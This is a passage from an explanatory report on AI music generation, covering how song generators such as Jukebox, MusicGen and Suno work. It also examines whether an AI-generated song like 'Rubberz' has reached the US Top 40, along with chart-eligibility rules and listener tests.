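| 2019 | Sept. 16 to Oct. 13, 2019, and March 10 to 14, 2020 | Generate 20 to 30 seconds of music as audio | Jukebox, which could sing (April 2020) |
| 2022 | June 12 to Aug. 3, 2022 | Generate songs several minutes long, with rough singing and no repeated chorus | MusicLM and MusicGen, which turn a description into mostly instrumental music (January and June 2023) |
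| 2023 | Oct. 11 to 24, 2023 | Generate cleaner instrumental music and short sung clips | Suno's public launch (December 2023) and Udio's (April 2024) |

Several of these systems came out within weeks or months of a survey. Grace and colleagues closed the 2016 survey on June 28, so nobody who answered it had heard "Daddy's Car" or WaveNet. AI Impacts closed the 2022 survey on August 3, five months before MusicLM came out.

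### Notes and raw sound in 2016

Most early music generators produced something like a score, which people or synthesizers then played. This approach dates from the 1950s and is much simpler than generating sound, but a score can't capture a singer's voice. Other programs could already sing a given tune or imitate an instrument. A single system that did everything was still "elusive" four years after the first survey, according to *Jukebox* (Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a later song generator.

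"Daddy's Car" shows how much work this left for people. Sony's Flow Machines software analyzed lead sheets, which give only a song's melody and chords, and composed a tune in the style of the Beatles. *Listen to “Daddy’s Car,” a Track Composed by Artifical Intelligence* (Freitag, 2016) reports that the French composer Benoît Carré wrote the lyrics and arranged and produced the track. According to The Paris Review, he also used another program to match the software's output to audio from existing recordings, then mixed the result. Lead sheets contain no sound, so the software didn't supply the singing either. The song could not have met the Top 40 milestone even at number one, because the system itself has to output the complete recording.

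WaveNet, from Google's AI lab DeepMind, generated the sound itself. A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. WaveNet predicted the next sample from the earlier ones, drew a value from its prediction, added it to the list and repeated the process 16,000 times for each second of audio. In their announcement, *WaveNet*, van den Oord and Dieleman (2016) write that researchers usually avoided raw audio "because it ticks so quickly". They call it "really surprising" that the method worked at all, so it would be harsh to blame survey respondents for not expecting it ten weeks earlier.

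Earlier in 2016, the lab that made WaveNet had published the systems that inspired it, which generated images one pixel at a time. A respondent who knew that work could have guessed that sound would be next, but would have had no example to listen to.

WaveNet was also a long way from writing songs. According to the technical paper, *WaveNet* (2016), its developers trained it on about 60 hours of solo piano and, separately, about 200 hours of mixed music. The results were often pleasant, but the genre, instruments and volume could change from one second to the next because the model based each prediction on only a short stretch of preceding audio. That stretch was about 300 milliseconds in the speech experiments, and even several seconds did not make the music consistent. Without a text to read, the speech version produced babble that included made-up words. *Conditioning Deep Generative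 Raw Audio Models for Structured Automatic Music* (2018) still described WaveNet as unable to handle melody or overall structure, and proposed pairing it with a separate model that wrote the notes.

### How compression made whole songs manageable

At CD quality, one channel of a four-minute song contains more than ten million samples:

4 × 60 × 44,100 = 10,584,000 samples

If a chorus comes back after a minute, a model that works on audio samples has to use information from 2.6 million steps earlier to make the second chorus match the first. For comparison, *Jukebox*, OpenAI's announcement of its song generator, notes that the company's language model GPT-2 worked with about 1,000 steps of text at a time.

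The solution was to compress the audio first and have the model generate the compressed version. A neural codec does the compressing, in three steps:

1. An encoder network cuts the recording into short frames and turns each frame into a list of numbers, h.
2. The codec compares h with the entries in a learned table, the codebook, and keeps only the number of the closest entry. This number is a token.
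3. A decoder network turns the tokens back into sound.

If the codebook entries are e₁, e₂ and so on, the token is the k for which the distance ‖h − eₖ‖ is smallest. During training, the developers adjust both networks and the codebook to bring the decoder's output as close as possible to the original recording. A codec can save so much space because recordings are full of regularities. Because the decoder has learned from many snare drums and held vowels, it can fill in much of the detail of a new one.

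According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), EnCodec, the codec in Meta's music generator MusicGen, takes in 32,000 samples a second and puts 640 in each frame, which makes 50 frames a second. A four-minute song therefore has 4 × 60 × 50 = 12,000 frames, one for every 882 samples of the CD-quality version. A chorus from a minute earlier is 3,000 frames back instead of 2.6 million CD-quality samples.

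One token per frame would give poor sound, so this codec uses four, each from a codebook with 2,048 entries. The first token gives a rough version of the frame, and the others correct the remaining error. That makes 200 tokens a second, or 48,000 for the song. Each token takes 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048), so the codec needs 2,200 bits a second, compared with about 700,000 for one channel of a CD.

Heavier compression makes a song easier to model but worse to listen to. Dhariwal and colleagues tested codecs that shortened the audio by factors of 8, 32 and 128, and found that the error in the reconstructed sound rose with each increase in compression. With the heaviest compression, much of the high-frequency sound disappeared. They added a penalty for errors in the frequencies, which restored some of the high-frequency sound but introduced a scratchy noise.

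More tokens don't always produce better music, though. *Modeling Music as a Time-Frequency Image* (2026) compares two versions of EnCodec, each paired with the same kind of generator. The version with 300 tokens a second led to worse music than the one with 200, probably because the generator had more to predict. The two versions also differ in sound quality and codebook size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the token rate.

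### Jukebox and the 2019 survey

OpenAI's Jukebox combined this kind of compression with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The Next Web (2020) covered its release on April 30, 2020. Zhang and colleagues had received the last answers to their corrected survey on March 14, about seven weeks earlier.

Once the codec has turned songs into tokens, a transformer can learn to continue a song in much the same way as it learns to continue a sentence. It splits the probability of a whole song into a chain of predictions:

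P(song) = P(z₁) × P(z₂ given z₁) × P(z₃ given z₁ and z₂) × …

Here z₁ is the first token, z₂ the second, and so on. At each step, the transformer assigns a probability to every entry in the codebook, and the program draws one entry at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the sequence. The decoder then turns the finished sequence into a recording.

Users can steer the song with information such as an artist, a genre or lyrics, because every prediction can depend on it. Without lyrics, Jukebox's singing was mostly babble, so Dhariwal and colleagues added a second network that processed the lyrics one character at a time. For each new token of music, the transformer gave every character a weight that set how much it affected that token. As the song progressed, the largest weights moved along the text, usually falling on the words being sung.

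The model had to learn this alignment itself, because the lyrics in its training data had no timings. At first the team spread each song's text evenly over its length. This worked surprisingly well but failed for fast genres such as hip-hop, so they used other software to isolate the vocals and find when each word occurred.

OpenAI trained Jukebox on 1.2 million songs. Jukebox could sing new words in a recognizable style for several minutes, whereas earlier raw-audio systems had managed 20 to 30 seconds. Its developers reported that they never heard a chorus repeat, that the melodies were usually less interesting than human ones and rarely memorable, and that the recordings had audible noise. *KaraSinger* (2021), a paper on a smaller singing model, adds that Jukebox tended to skip words. OpenAI showed the system to ten musicians, who didn't find it immediately useful in their work.

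The chorus was missing because of how Jukebox worked. It first generated a heavily compressed outline of the song, with one token for every 128 audio samples, or about 83,000 tokens for four minutes. The transformer could use only the last 8,192 tokens, which covered 24 seconds, so the first chorus was usually too far back to affect the second. The model did receive the song's total length and its current position, so it could imitate introductions and endings.

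Jukebox was also slow, taking about nine hours to generate each minute of music, or about 36 hours for a four-minute song. For each minute, the outline took one hour, and two further models took eight hours to fill in the detail. The most detailed version had 16 times as many tokens as the outline, and the program had to generate them in order.

Generation this slow would have ruled out a popular app, but not the Top 40 milestone, which sets no limit on time or cost. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, gives the same rate, three hours for 20 seconds of music on a single processor. OpenAI had used 512 of these processors to train the outline model. If each had worked on a separate song, they could have made 1,000 four-minute songs in about three days, and a person could have chosen the best. The weak melodies and missing choruses were a much bigger obstacle, because a memorable chorus does much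 to make a pop song a hit.

A well-read respondent in 2019 could have foreseen some of this. Researchers had published both the transformer and the method of turning audio into codebook tokens in 2017. Dhariwal and colleagues also cite a 2018 NeurIPS paper by Dieleman, van den Oord and Simonyan on generating realistic music as raw audio. Zhang and colleagues invited everyone who had published at that conference, so they contacted people who worked on the problem. But only 25 people answered the Top 40 question, and there may have been no music specialist among them.

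A few people at OpenAI knew much more. According to the company's timeline, its first raw-audio model worked in July 2019. In September, with a larger and more varied set of training songs, the model could produce full-length songs, and clear singing followed in January 2020. The survey took place partway through this work, while it was still unpublished.

### What was public in 2022 and 2023

By June 2022, Jukebox's paper, code and trained model had been public for two years. The 2022 survey was therefore the first conducted after the decisive methods had been published together in a working system, which compressed audio, generated tokens with a large model, and used lyrics to steer the voice. A forecaster could have gone through Jukebox's faults and asked which ones a better codec, a longer memory and more computing power would fix.

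In mid-2022 Jukebox was two years old and no public system had clearly replaced it, so a respondent could reasonably have concluded that progress on singing had stalled. The next important systems largely did little with singing. Google's MusicLM (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, *MusicLM*, 2023) generated music from a written description such as "a calming violin melody backed by a distorted guitar riff". It could also change the style of a hummed or whistled tune, but it had no input for lyrics. *Sparks of Large Audio Models* (2023) reports that MusicLM produced clips of up to five minutes, misunderstood negations and did not follow the order of events in a description.

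MusicGen followed in June 2023. Earlier systems, including Jukebox and MusicLM, ran several models in sequence, while Copet, Kreuk and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation*, used one transformer. Their main trick was how they arranged the tokens, of which each frame of audio has four. Generating these one at a time would take 48,000 steps for a four-minute song. MusicGen can instead generate four tokens at once, one in each of four streams, with each stream running one frame behind the one before it. The model can then use a frame's first token when it generates the second. This takes only about 12,000 steps, although Copet and colleagues trained the model on excerpts of 30 seconds or less.

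MusicGen had little singing to learn from. According to *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on musical form, 10,000 of the model's 20,000 hours of training music came from stock collections without vocals. *A Survey of AI Music Generation Tools and Models* (2023), from two months before the 2023 fieldwork, describes singing as the feature that set Jukebox apart from other generators at its release.

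By then, developers also had a second way to generate music. *Large Language Models* notes that the newest systems follow the image generator Stable Diffusion, which also works on compressed data. During training, developers add random noise to compressed songs, and a network learns to predict the noise so that a program can remove it. To make a new song, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until music is left. It works on a whole passage at once instead of from beginning to end, which can make it faster. Lyrics and descriptions influence the prediction at every step, much as they do with a transformer.

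The 2023 survey closed just before the general public could generate full songs with AI. Suno, a start-up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already had a test version on the chat service Discord that made short clips with singing, so a respondent who followed AI music closely could have heard early examples. Suno opened to the general public in December 2023, and its third version, released in March 2024, made two-minute songs from a short prompt. Udio, a rival founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, launched that April. Both produced vocals, backing and song structure together, including repeated choruses.

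Most respondents probably had systems other than song generators in mind. Grace and colleagues call the year before their survey "eventful", and the launches they list are all chatbots and language models, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. If researchers became more optimistic about AI-written songs between 2022 and 2023, they may have been extrapolating from progress in text generation.

The survey counted a task as feasible if a top lab could do it within a year. A start-up with far less money than Google or OpenAI released a generator of full songs two months after the survey and a much better one five months after. So if the AI songs of 2024 were good enough for the Top 40, the milestone was already feasible when the forecasters were estimating how many years away it was. Listener tests can help to settle whether the songs were good enough.

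### Song generators in late 2026

Suno released version 6 of its generator on September 9, 2026. According to Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026), users can start from text, a voice memo, an image or a video. They can also change part of a finished song with an instruction such as "Change the chorus so it's sung by a gospel choir", or replace one word of the lyrics without changing anything else. With Jukebox, a new attempt at one minute of music took nine hours. Suno also describes v6 as reliably polished in every genre, but this is advertising, not a test result.

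The source of the training music has changed too. OpenAI crawled the web to collect music for Jukebox, whereas Suno trained v6 with help from the record companies Warner and BMG (Bonifacic, 2026, *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner*). Suno will also retire all its earlier models, as it agreed to do in a November 2025 settlement with Warner (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). After that, anyone judging what Suno could do in 2024 will have to rely on songs that people saved at the time.

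The new editing tools also make it harder to tell whether a song is AI-generated. If someone hums a tune into a phone and v6 turns it into a finished track with a synthetic singer, the song is AI-generated. If the person uploads a proper vocal and keeps it in the final mix, the song is only AI-assisted, even if the model made everything else. A listener might not be able to tell the difference.

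## Has an AI-generated song reached the US Top 40?

Nobody has identified an AI-generated song in the US Top 40, so the milestone is still unmet if it requires a song to reach that chart position. The closest known case is "Rubberz" by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, which reached No. 58 on the Hot 100 in the summer of 2026. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated* (2026) reported that position on August 4. Defector's column *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts*, written after the rapper had admitted to using AI, still listed No. 58 as the song's peak.

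At No. 58, "Rubberz" was 18 places short of the Top 40. If it or another AI-generated song reached the Top 40 in the fall, the answer would change. Given how much coverage "Rubberz" received at No. 58, an openly AI-made Top 40 hit would be hard to miss, but one whose makers hid their use of AI could much more easily go unnoticed. The people behind "Rubberz" denied for about two months that AI had made it.

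### The dispute over "Rubberz"

Fenix Flexin is a founding member of the rap group Shoreline Mafia, but "Rubberz" is 1980s-style synth-pop with a British-sounding singer. Some listeners suspected AI when he shared snippets before the release, which HotNewHipHop dates to June 5, 2026. The site's reviewer assumed the rapper was putting on an accent and praised the vocal as both easygoing and yearning.

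A week later, Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026) covered his denial. His producer, Purps On The Beat, denied it too. According to Catlin's *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer* (2026), the rapper insisted for a long time that he had freestyled the song in the studio.

Meanwhile the song became popular. In a release issued when its Hot 100 peak was still No. 63, the publicity firm Audible Treats claimed more than 45 million streams, a rate of 1.2 million a day, and first place on Shazam's global chart, which ranks the songs that people use the app to identify. These are a publicist's figures, and they may include listeners abroad, who don't count toward the Hot 100. If every stream had come from a paying subscriber in the US, a week at 1.2 million streams a day would count as 84,000 sales under the chart's formula. The true figure was probably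 a good deal lower, but a few thousand loyal buyers couldn't have made the song this popular.

The same release mentions a No. 24 ranking on rhythmic radio, a format that leans toward hip-hop, R&B and dance music. That ranking covers only one group of stations, so it doesn't make "Rubberz" a US Top 40 hit.

In the last week of July, a hip-hop producer called Medasin posted a video arguing that "Rubberz" was "fully" AI-generated. He named the program as Treblo, a song generator formerly called Sonauto AI. As Stereogum describes it, he had three main pieces of evidence:

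- He could easily reproduce the vocal style of "Rubberz" with Treblo.
- Treblo's output kept reusing lyrical ideas that also appear in "Rubberz".
- One of the early audio snippets had "Sonauto" in its filename.

The filename is the strongest of these pieces of evidence because it connects this particular song to Treblo. The vocal style is weaker evidence because it shows only that Treblo could have made the song. The repeated lyrics are suggestive, but they would be weaker evidence if Treblo's developers had trained a newer version on "Rubberz" or on songs that imitate it.

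Fenix Flexin responded by posting the song's stems, the separate tracks for voice, drums and so on that a producer mixes together. They looked like good evidence, since someone who had recorded the song in a studio would have them. Medasin then made a second video showing how easily software can split a finished recording into stems. According to Catlin, Medasin said the posted stems matched the four that such software produces: vocals, instruments, bass and drums. Fenix Flexin later deleted his video.

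On August 3, Treblo released a tool that estimates whether a recording came from its generator. Stereogum uploaded the MP3 of "Rubberz" from SoundCloud and got the result "Very likely Treblo". Treblo says the tool wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 songs made without its generator.

This is strong evidence even for someone who found Medasin only half convincing. If 20,000 songs were under similar suspicion, half of them were made with Treblo, and the detection tool caught 90% of those (an invented figure), it would correctly flag 9,000 songs and wrongly flag at most one. The chance that a flagged song was not made with Treblo would then be about 1 in 9,000. If the true error rate were a hundred times the company's figure, the chance would still be only about 1 in 90.

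The calculation would be less reassuring for a song found by scanning a huge catalog, since even rare errors occur often among millions of recordings. But "Rubberz" was already under suspicion for other reasons. The main reservation is that the company was testing its own product, and a hit is good advertising for a song generator.

Treblo's co-founder Ryan Tremblay also commented on the song, telling the writer Marcus Lawrence that somebody seemed to have found a hugely popular sound with the company's model. He didn't name a user or say what they had typed in.

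A few days later, Fenix Flexin largely withdrew his denial. In a reply to a fan on Instagram, he wrote that he had never said he didn't use AI: "I said it had nun to do with the recording process." He added that he hadn't known what the app was until they mixed the song and people began commenting, and he defended AI as a tool.

### How much of "Rubberz" did AI make?

The admission leaves two incompatible accounts of the song. In Medasin's version, Treblo produced the whole track, and Fenix Flexin then layered his own voice on top to make it look real. If so, "Rubberz" would be AI-generated, because a model made both the main vocal and the music. It would also meet the survey's condition that the system output the complete song, since Treblo had finished a full recording before anyone added to it.

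According to the rapper, AI had nothing to do with the recording. If so, people sang and played the song and then used AI while mixing it, perhaps to change the voice, which would make the song AI-assisted. The "Sonauto" filename doesn't rule this out, because mixing also comes before a release. His remark about the app could also mean that somebody else on the project had used it.

Suno's v6 can start from a voice memo. If Treblo had a similar feature, the rapper might have freestyled into a microphone and had the program sing the result again over new music. His story about the freestyle would then be partly true, but the song would still be AI-generated, because the model would have produced the finished vocal and music.

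Medasin's version seems the most likely. He could recreate the voice with the program, and Tremblay spoke of someone using the model to find a sound, which would be an odd way to describe an effect added during mixing. Defector's columnist also recalls the rapper trying to keep up a British accent in interviews and live performances "to sell the illusion". But neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, such as the original studio session or the Treblo account's history.

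It is also unknown who wrote the words. In Defector's view they have the hallmarks of a rap lyric, but Medasin's examples suggest that Treblo could have supplied some of them. Who wrote them doesn't affect the classification. Nor is it known how many versions somebody generated before choosing this one, so it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the person who picked it.

### The other candidates

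Several other songs have appeared in headlines about AI on the charts, and each falls short for at least one clear reason.

| Song | Best-known chart positions | What AI made | Why it doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rubberz", Fenix Flexin | Hot 100: 58 | Probably the main vocal and the music | Outside the Top 40 |
| "I Run", HAVEN., original version | UK: 56; Australia: 8; withheld from the Hot 100 | The female lead vocal, made from a man's singing | No Hot 100 entry; people made the music |
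| "I Run", re-recording with Kaitlin Aragon | UK: 9; US Bubbling Under Hot 100: 18 | Not the lead vocal | Human singer; outside the Hot 100 |
| "Walk My Walk", Breaking Rust | US Country Digital Song Sales: 1 | The song and the fictional act | Wrong chart |
| "How Was I Supposed to Know?", Xania Monet | US Hot R&B Songs: 20; Adult R&B Airplay: 30 | The vocal and the music | Wrong charts |
| "Papaoutai (Afro Soul)", mikeeysmind and Chill77 | US World Digital Song Sales: 2; Global 200: 172 | A new recording of an existing song | Wrong charts; a cover |

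The headlines about "Walk My Walk" were the most misleading. Tangermann names the chart, Country Digital Song Sales, in the first sentence of *Billboard's Top Country Song Is Currently AI Slop*, but a reader who saw only the headline would imagine a much bigger hit. Semancik (2025) notes in *Your new favorite band may be AI* that topping this chart is less remarkable than a place on the Hot 100. Josh Antonuccio, a music industry specialist at Ohio University, told him that a number one on any Billboard chart still felt significant. That is a fair comment on the industry, but a download chart doesn't show whether a song could reach the Top 40.

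Xania Monet's results are better evidence of popularity, because radio stations chose to play one of the songs. Telisha "Nikki" Jones writes Monet's lyrics and uses Suno to generate the rest. "How Was I Supposed to Know?" was the first AI song on any Billboard radio chart, and "Let Go, Let God" reached No. 3 on Hot Gospel Songs. Both songs are AI-generated, but neither had a large enough audience to reach the US Top 40.

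"Papaoutai (Afro Soul)" is also a cover of a song by the Belgian musician Stromae. The survey question required a system that could compose a song, so the cover would not have qualified even if it had reached number one on the Hot 100. Josh Fawaz's AI-voiced version of "Like a Prayer", which drew attention in Australia, fails for the same reason.

A song can be popular online, and play constantly in short videos, without getting enough streams, sales or radio plays to reach the Hot 100. *The ‘Puerto Rico Song’ Is the Song of the Summer* (Wexler, 2026), published ten days after "Rubberz" came out, makes that claim about another AI-made song.

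### Why "I Run" missed the Hot 100

"I Run" nearly became an earlier precedent, though it is harder to classify. The British producers Harrison Walker and Jacob Donaghue released it under the name HAVEN. on October 29, 2025. Walker wrote and sang the song, and Suno turned his voice into a woman's. The two men say they produced the music themselves in ordinary studio software. By that account, the song is AI-assisted, even though listeners hear a synthetic voice.

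The song spread quickly on TikTok. Official US streams rose from about 290,000 between October 31 and November 3 to more than 3.5 million between November 7 and 10. Some listeners thought they were hearing the British singer Jorja Smith, who said she wasn't on it. Her label and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) sent takedown notices, and streaming services began to remove the song.

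The new Hot 100 did not include "I Run". The music blog DJROBBLOG (2025) cites a data account, which it rates as about 99% accurate, that had expected the song to debut in the low 60s. The blog first took the omission as a sign that Billboard wanted the Hot 100 to be for human artists. Billboard then gave a narrower reason. Complex's *HAVEN.'s Viral Track "I Run" Embroiled in Charts Controversy Over AI Speculation* quotes Billboard's statement that it may withhold or remove titles "known to be involved in active legal disputes related to copyright infringement".

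The song's run ended abruptly. Official Charts' *I RUN* lists the original at No. 56 in its only week on the main British singles chart, the week ending November 13. Three days later it was at No. 9 in an interim update, but it never returned to the full weekly chart.

Walker and Donaghue released a new version on November 21 with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon. This version reached No. 9 in the UK and spent 24 weeks in the top 100, according to Official Charts' *Chart history of I RUN*. In the US, it peaked at No. 18 on Bubbling Under, a list of songs just below the Hot 100.

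It is unclear whether the original would have become a US Top 40 hit if the services had left it alone. Its audience was growing fast, and a projected debut in the low 60s would have been a good start. The re-recording, which kept the same tune, did far better in Britain than in America, but by then the original had lost its momentum. Even a higher position wouldn't have met the milestone, because people made the music.

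### Billboard's policy on AI songs

Billboard lets AI-generated songs onto its charts. *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?*, published by the music distributor RouteNote, says Billboard had not banned AI music when Australia's chart compiler brought in a rule on it in August 2026. In November 2025, Billboard told ABC News that at least six AI acts had charted in the previous few months, according to DJROBBLOG. "Rubberz" then rose from No. 63 to No. 58 while people were openly accusing its makers of using AI.

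Billboard's different treatment of "I Run" and "Rubberz" supports its explanation that the problem was copyright rather than AI. An unwritten rule against AI on the Hot 100 should have applied at least as strongly to "Rubberz", in which AI probably played a larger part. The obvious difference is that "I Run" attracted dozens of takedown notices for allegedly imitating a known singer. However, Billboard could have changed its mind between the two cases, since it wasn't applying a published AI policy in either.

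The lack of a policy has annoyed some people in the music business. Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW* complains that Billboard seemed content to let AI onto its charts without addressing the issue directly. It suggests excluding the songs, giving them their own charts, or at least labeling them.

Billboard uses a detector from the French streaming service Deezer to identify which chart songs are AI-generated, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*. Luminate has also started to flag AI songs and artists in its database, and RouteNote says that customers should see the labels later in 2026. These tools don't exclude AI songs themselves, but they would make a ban fairly easy to introduce.

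The existing rule on legal disputes could also exclude more AI songs than it seems. A rights holder who thinks a synthetic voice sounds like one of its singers can send takedown notices, and Billboard may then withhold the song before any court rules. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno over its training data, but the rule doesn't seem to cover every song made with Suno, because Billboard's statement refers to disputed titles rather than disputes with a company.

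### Rules elsewhere, and what the record companies want

The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) has gone further. Since the chart dated August 31, 2026, it has required recordings to be "substantially human made" and free of concerns about manipulated streams. ARIA described the rule as excluding wholly AI-generated recordings, but in its own example, a song with an AI-generated lead vocal is ineligible even if people played every instrument. A song with a human lead and AI backing vocals can still chart.

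On that basis, "Rubberz" would be ineligible in Australia if Medasin is right about it. The original "I Run", which reached No. 8 there in 2025, is a harder case. A man sang the lead, but listeners hear a model's output, and ARIA's example doesn't make clear whether a transformed vocal counts as AI-generated.

A group of 11 music companies wants chart compilers around the world to adopt something similar. It includes all three major labels (Universal, Sony and Warner) and independents such as BMG, Concord and HYBE. Its proposal of July 29, 2026 came out in the same week as Medasin's first video. As Music Business Worldwide sets it out, compilers should exclude a recording developed with generative AI if there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of six conditions:

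1. The AI services used are authorized and lawful.
2. The recording is substantially human made.
3. It raises no concerns about manipulated streams or charts.
4. It complies with the law, including copyright and rights over a person's voice or likeness.
5. Its release doesn't breach the AI service's own terms.
6. Streaming services or other outlets tell consumers about the use of AI where laws or industry standards call for it.

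The second condition matters most for the milestone. A properly labeled song from a fully licensed generator, with honest streams, would still be ineligible if a model had made nearly all of it. Because the standard is only "reason to believe", a compiler wouldn't need proof that a song was mostly AI. Medasin's first video might therefore have been enough to exclude "Rubberz" while its makers were still denying everything.

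The companies say their rules would protect human creativity and keep fraudulent streams out of the charts. Deezer's figures give some support to the concern about fraud. Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, and on peak days they made up more than half of all new uploads. They accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer says up to 85% of the streams on such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still held, genuine listening to AI tracks could have been as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. But a rule against manipulated streams would address the fraud without excluding AI songs that people actually play.

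The record companies' interest in their proposal goes beyond the accuracy of the charts, because the proposal would remove competing songs from a ranking that brings publicity.

Under a separate labeling campaign by the RIAA and its global counterpart, the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), artists, labels and distributors would voluntarily mark a track as AI-generated if AI made the whole track, the lead vocal or a key instrumental part. They would mark it as AI-assisted if people made most of it. This definition of AI-generated is broader than the survey milestone's, which requires a model to produce both the main vocal and the music. "I Run" could therefore be labeled AI-generated even if people made too much of it to meet the milestone.

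Believe and its distribution service TuneCore automatically block tracks made wholly or partly with unlicensed AI generators, before a chart compiler has to consider them. TIDAL announced in June that it would stop paying royalties on fully AI-generated tracks. Listeners could still play these tracks on TIDAL, but their makers would have less reason to promote them.

### Could a US rule stop the chart reading from being met?

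If Billboard adopted ARIA's test, no openly AI-generated song could reach the Top 40, because every such song has an AI lead vocal.

Under the rule, an AI-generated song could still enter the Top 40 if its makers hid how they had made it and nobody found out in time. If the truth came out later, the song would still meet the chart reading because it had entered the Top 40, even if Billboard then removed it. The outcome would depend on how well people can conceal their use of AI, which is a strange way to judge a forecast about music technology.

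A forecaster could avoid this by asking whether an AI-generated song had earned enough streams, sales and radio plays for a Top 40 place, whether or not Billboard listed it. The data account did roughly this for "I Run" when it estimated a debut in the low 60s. Luminate could do it more reliably, since it has the data behind the chart. The method would fail if streaming services also removed the song or refused to recommend it, because the song would then never get the audience it needed.

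Billboard had no such rule during the summer of 2026, so "Rubberz" was eligible for the Top 40. It was not popular enough to get there by early September. Policy may better explain any gap that remains in later years.

### Hidden AI use and the idea of a "first"

Stereogum called "Rubberz" the first AI-generated hit on the Hot 100, and Defector also called it a first. It is safer to call it the first one detected. Its makers left a program's name in a filename and chose a voice that other users of that program could reproduce. A more careful producer might have avoided detection by renaming the file, having a person sing over the most recognizable passages, and not disclosing the use of AI.

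Detectors make this harder, but they have limits. Treblo's tool detects only Treblo's output, so a song from another generator should pass undetected. Deezer's is more useful to Billboard because it isn't limited to one generator's songs, but a detector with few false alarms can still miss AI songs. Human additions could also make a mostly synthetic recording harder to detect.

Disclosure of AI use depends mainly on the honesty of artists, labels and distributors. Spotify began testing AI tags in its song credits in April 2026, but only for artists who choose to report their use of AI. Apple Music relies on labels and distributors to supply its tags. Neither system would have identified "Rubberz" in June, when the people who knew how it was made were denying that AI was involved.

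Even when artists are open about using AI, it can be unclear whether their music is AI-generated or only AI-assisted. Catlin reports that the rapper Tyga said he had used AI on his album *$tarface*, but that "all the vocals are all me". Defector describes the same album as AI-generated. If Tyga is right about the vocals, it is AI-assisted. AI tools have also become common in studio work, and Charli XCX used an AI plug-in for one song on *Music, Fashion, Film*. A count of every song made with any AI would probably include plenty of hits, but almost none of them would show whether an AI system can produce a whole song.

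An AI-generated song may already have reached the Top 40 without anyone noticing, in which case the milestone was met earlier than the public record indicates. People could also mistake a song for AI-generated because its vocal is strange and heavily processed, when a person actually sang it. The first possibility is the bigger concern, because people who use a song generator have good reasons to hide it, such as avoiding bad publicity or removal from a chart.

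## Are AI-generated songs good enough to reach the Top 40?

AI-generated songs are probably good enough to reach the Top 40, as long as a person picks out the best ones and they get a proper release. The evidence is indirect, because the best-documented listening tests compare AI songs with obscure human recordings rather than current hits.

These tests measure three things that are easy to confuse: whether people can tell that a song is AI-generated, whether they like it as much as human music, and whether they would play it again. Only the third is close to what the Hot 100 counts. Whether listeners can tell that a song is AI-generated does not determine whether they will play it repeatedly.

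### Can listeners tell?

The best-known figure comes from a survey the polling company Ipsos ran for Deezer in October 2025. Ipsos played two AI-generated tracks and one human one to 9,000 adults in eight countries, and asked them to judge whether each was AI-generated. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of them failed. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) adds that all three clips were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

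The 97% figure is less informative than it sounds. If "failed" means making at least one mistake, someone who tossed a coin for each track would fail 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Respondents did even worse, so they must have leaned toward wrong answers, perhaps because they assumed that most music is human. If everyone had called each track human 80% of the time regardless of how it sounded, only 3.2% would have got all three right (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). A test with one old rock recording also can't show how well AI imitates current pop.

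*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful test, run in June and July 2025. The AI songs were ones that Suno users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025, so they came from several versions of the generator. The human songs came from Jamendo, a site for independent artists. Each listener heard four pairs of songs and tried to pick out the AI song in each. Two pairs were random, and two came from a set of ten pairs that software had found to be very similar. A fifth pair, which included the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, was used to screen out people who weren't paying attention, leaving 308 listeners, mostly Portuguese speakers.

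When listeners tried to pick the AI song from a random pair, they were right 53% of the time, which is statistically no better than guessing. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics. Presumably odd singing is easier to notice when the songs are otherwise alike. Listeners often mentioned the vocals when explaining their choices. Those who focused on vocals and technical details did better, as did those who had played music for more than ten years.

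These percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which people said both songs were AI-generated, neither was, or they couldn't decide. If those answers count as mistakes, listeners identified the AI song only about a third of the time. The evidence on pop is also very limited, since each of the two sets contained only one AI pop song.

Listeners may notice AI singing more easily than AI composition. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) played 71 people with musical training 18 melodic excerpts, each made by AI, by people or by both. How a melody was made had only a very small effect on who the listeners thought had made it.

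The choice of generator matters a lot. In the blind comparisons in *Melody or Machine* (2025), a paper on detecting AI songs, some generators scored higher than human songs for realism. The researchers used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

expected share for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

The team's Udio songs were rated 1093, compared with 887 for Udio songs from an existing dataset. Listeners should therefore prefer the team's songs about 77% of the time, even though both sets came from the same company's generator. A single figure for whether people can recognize "AI music" does not show differences this large.

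### Do listeners like the songs as much?

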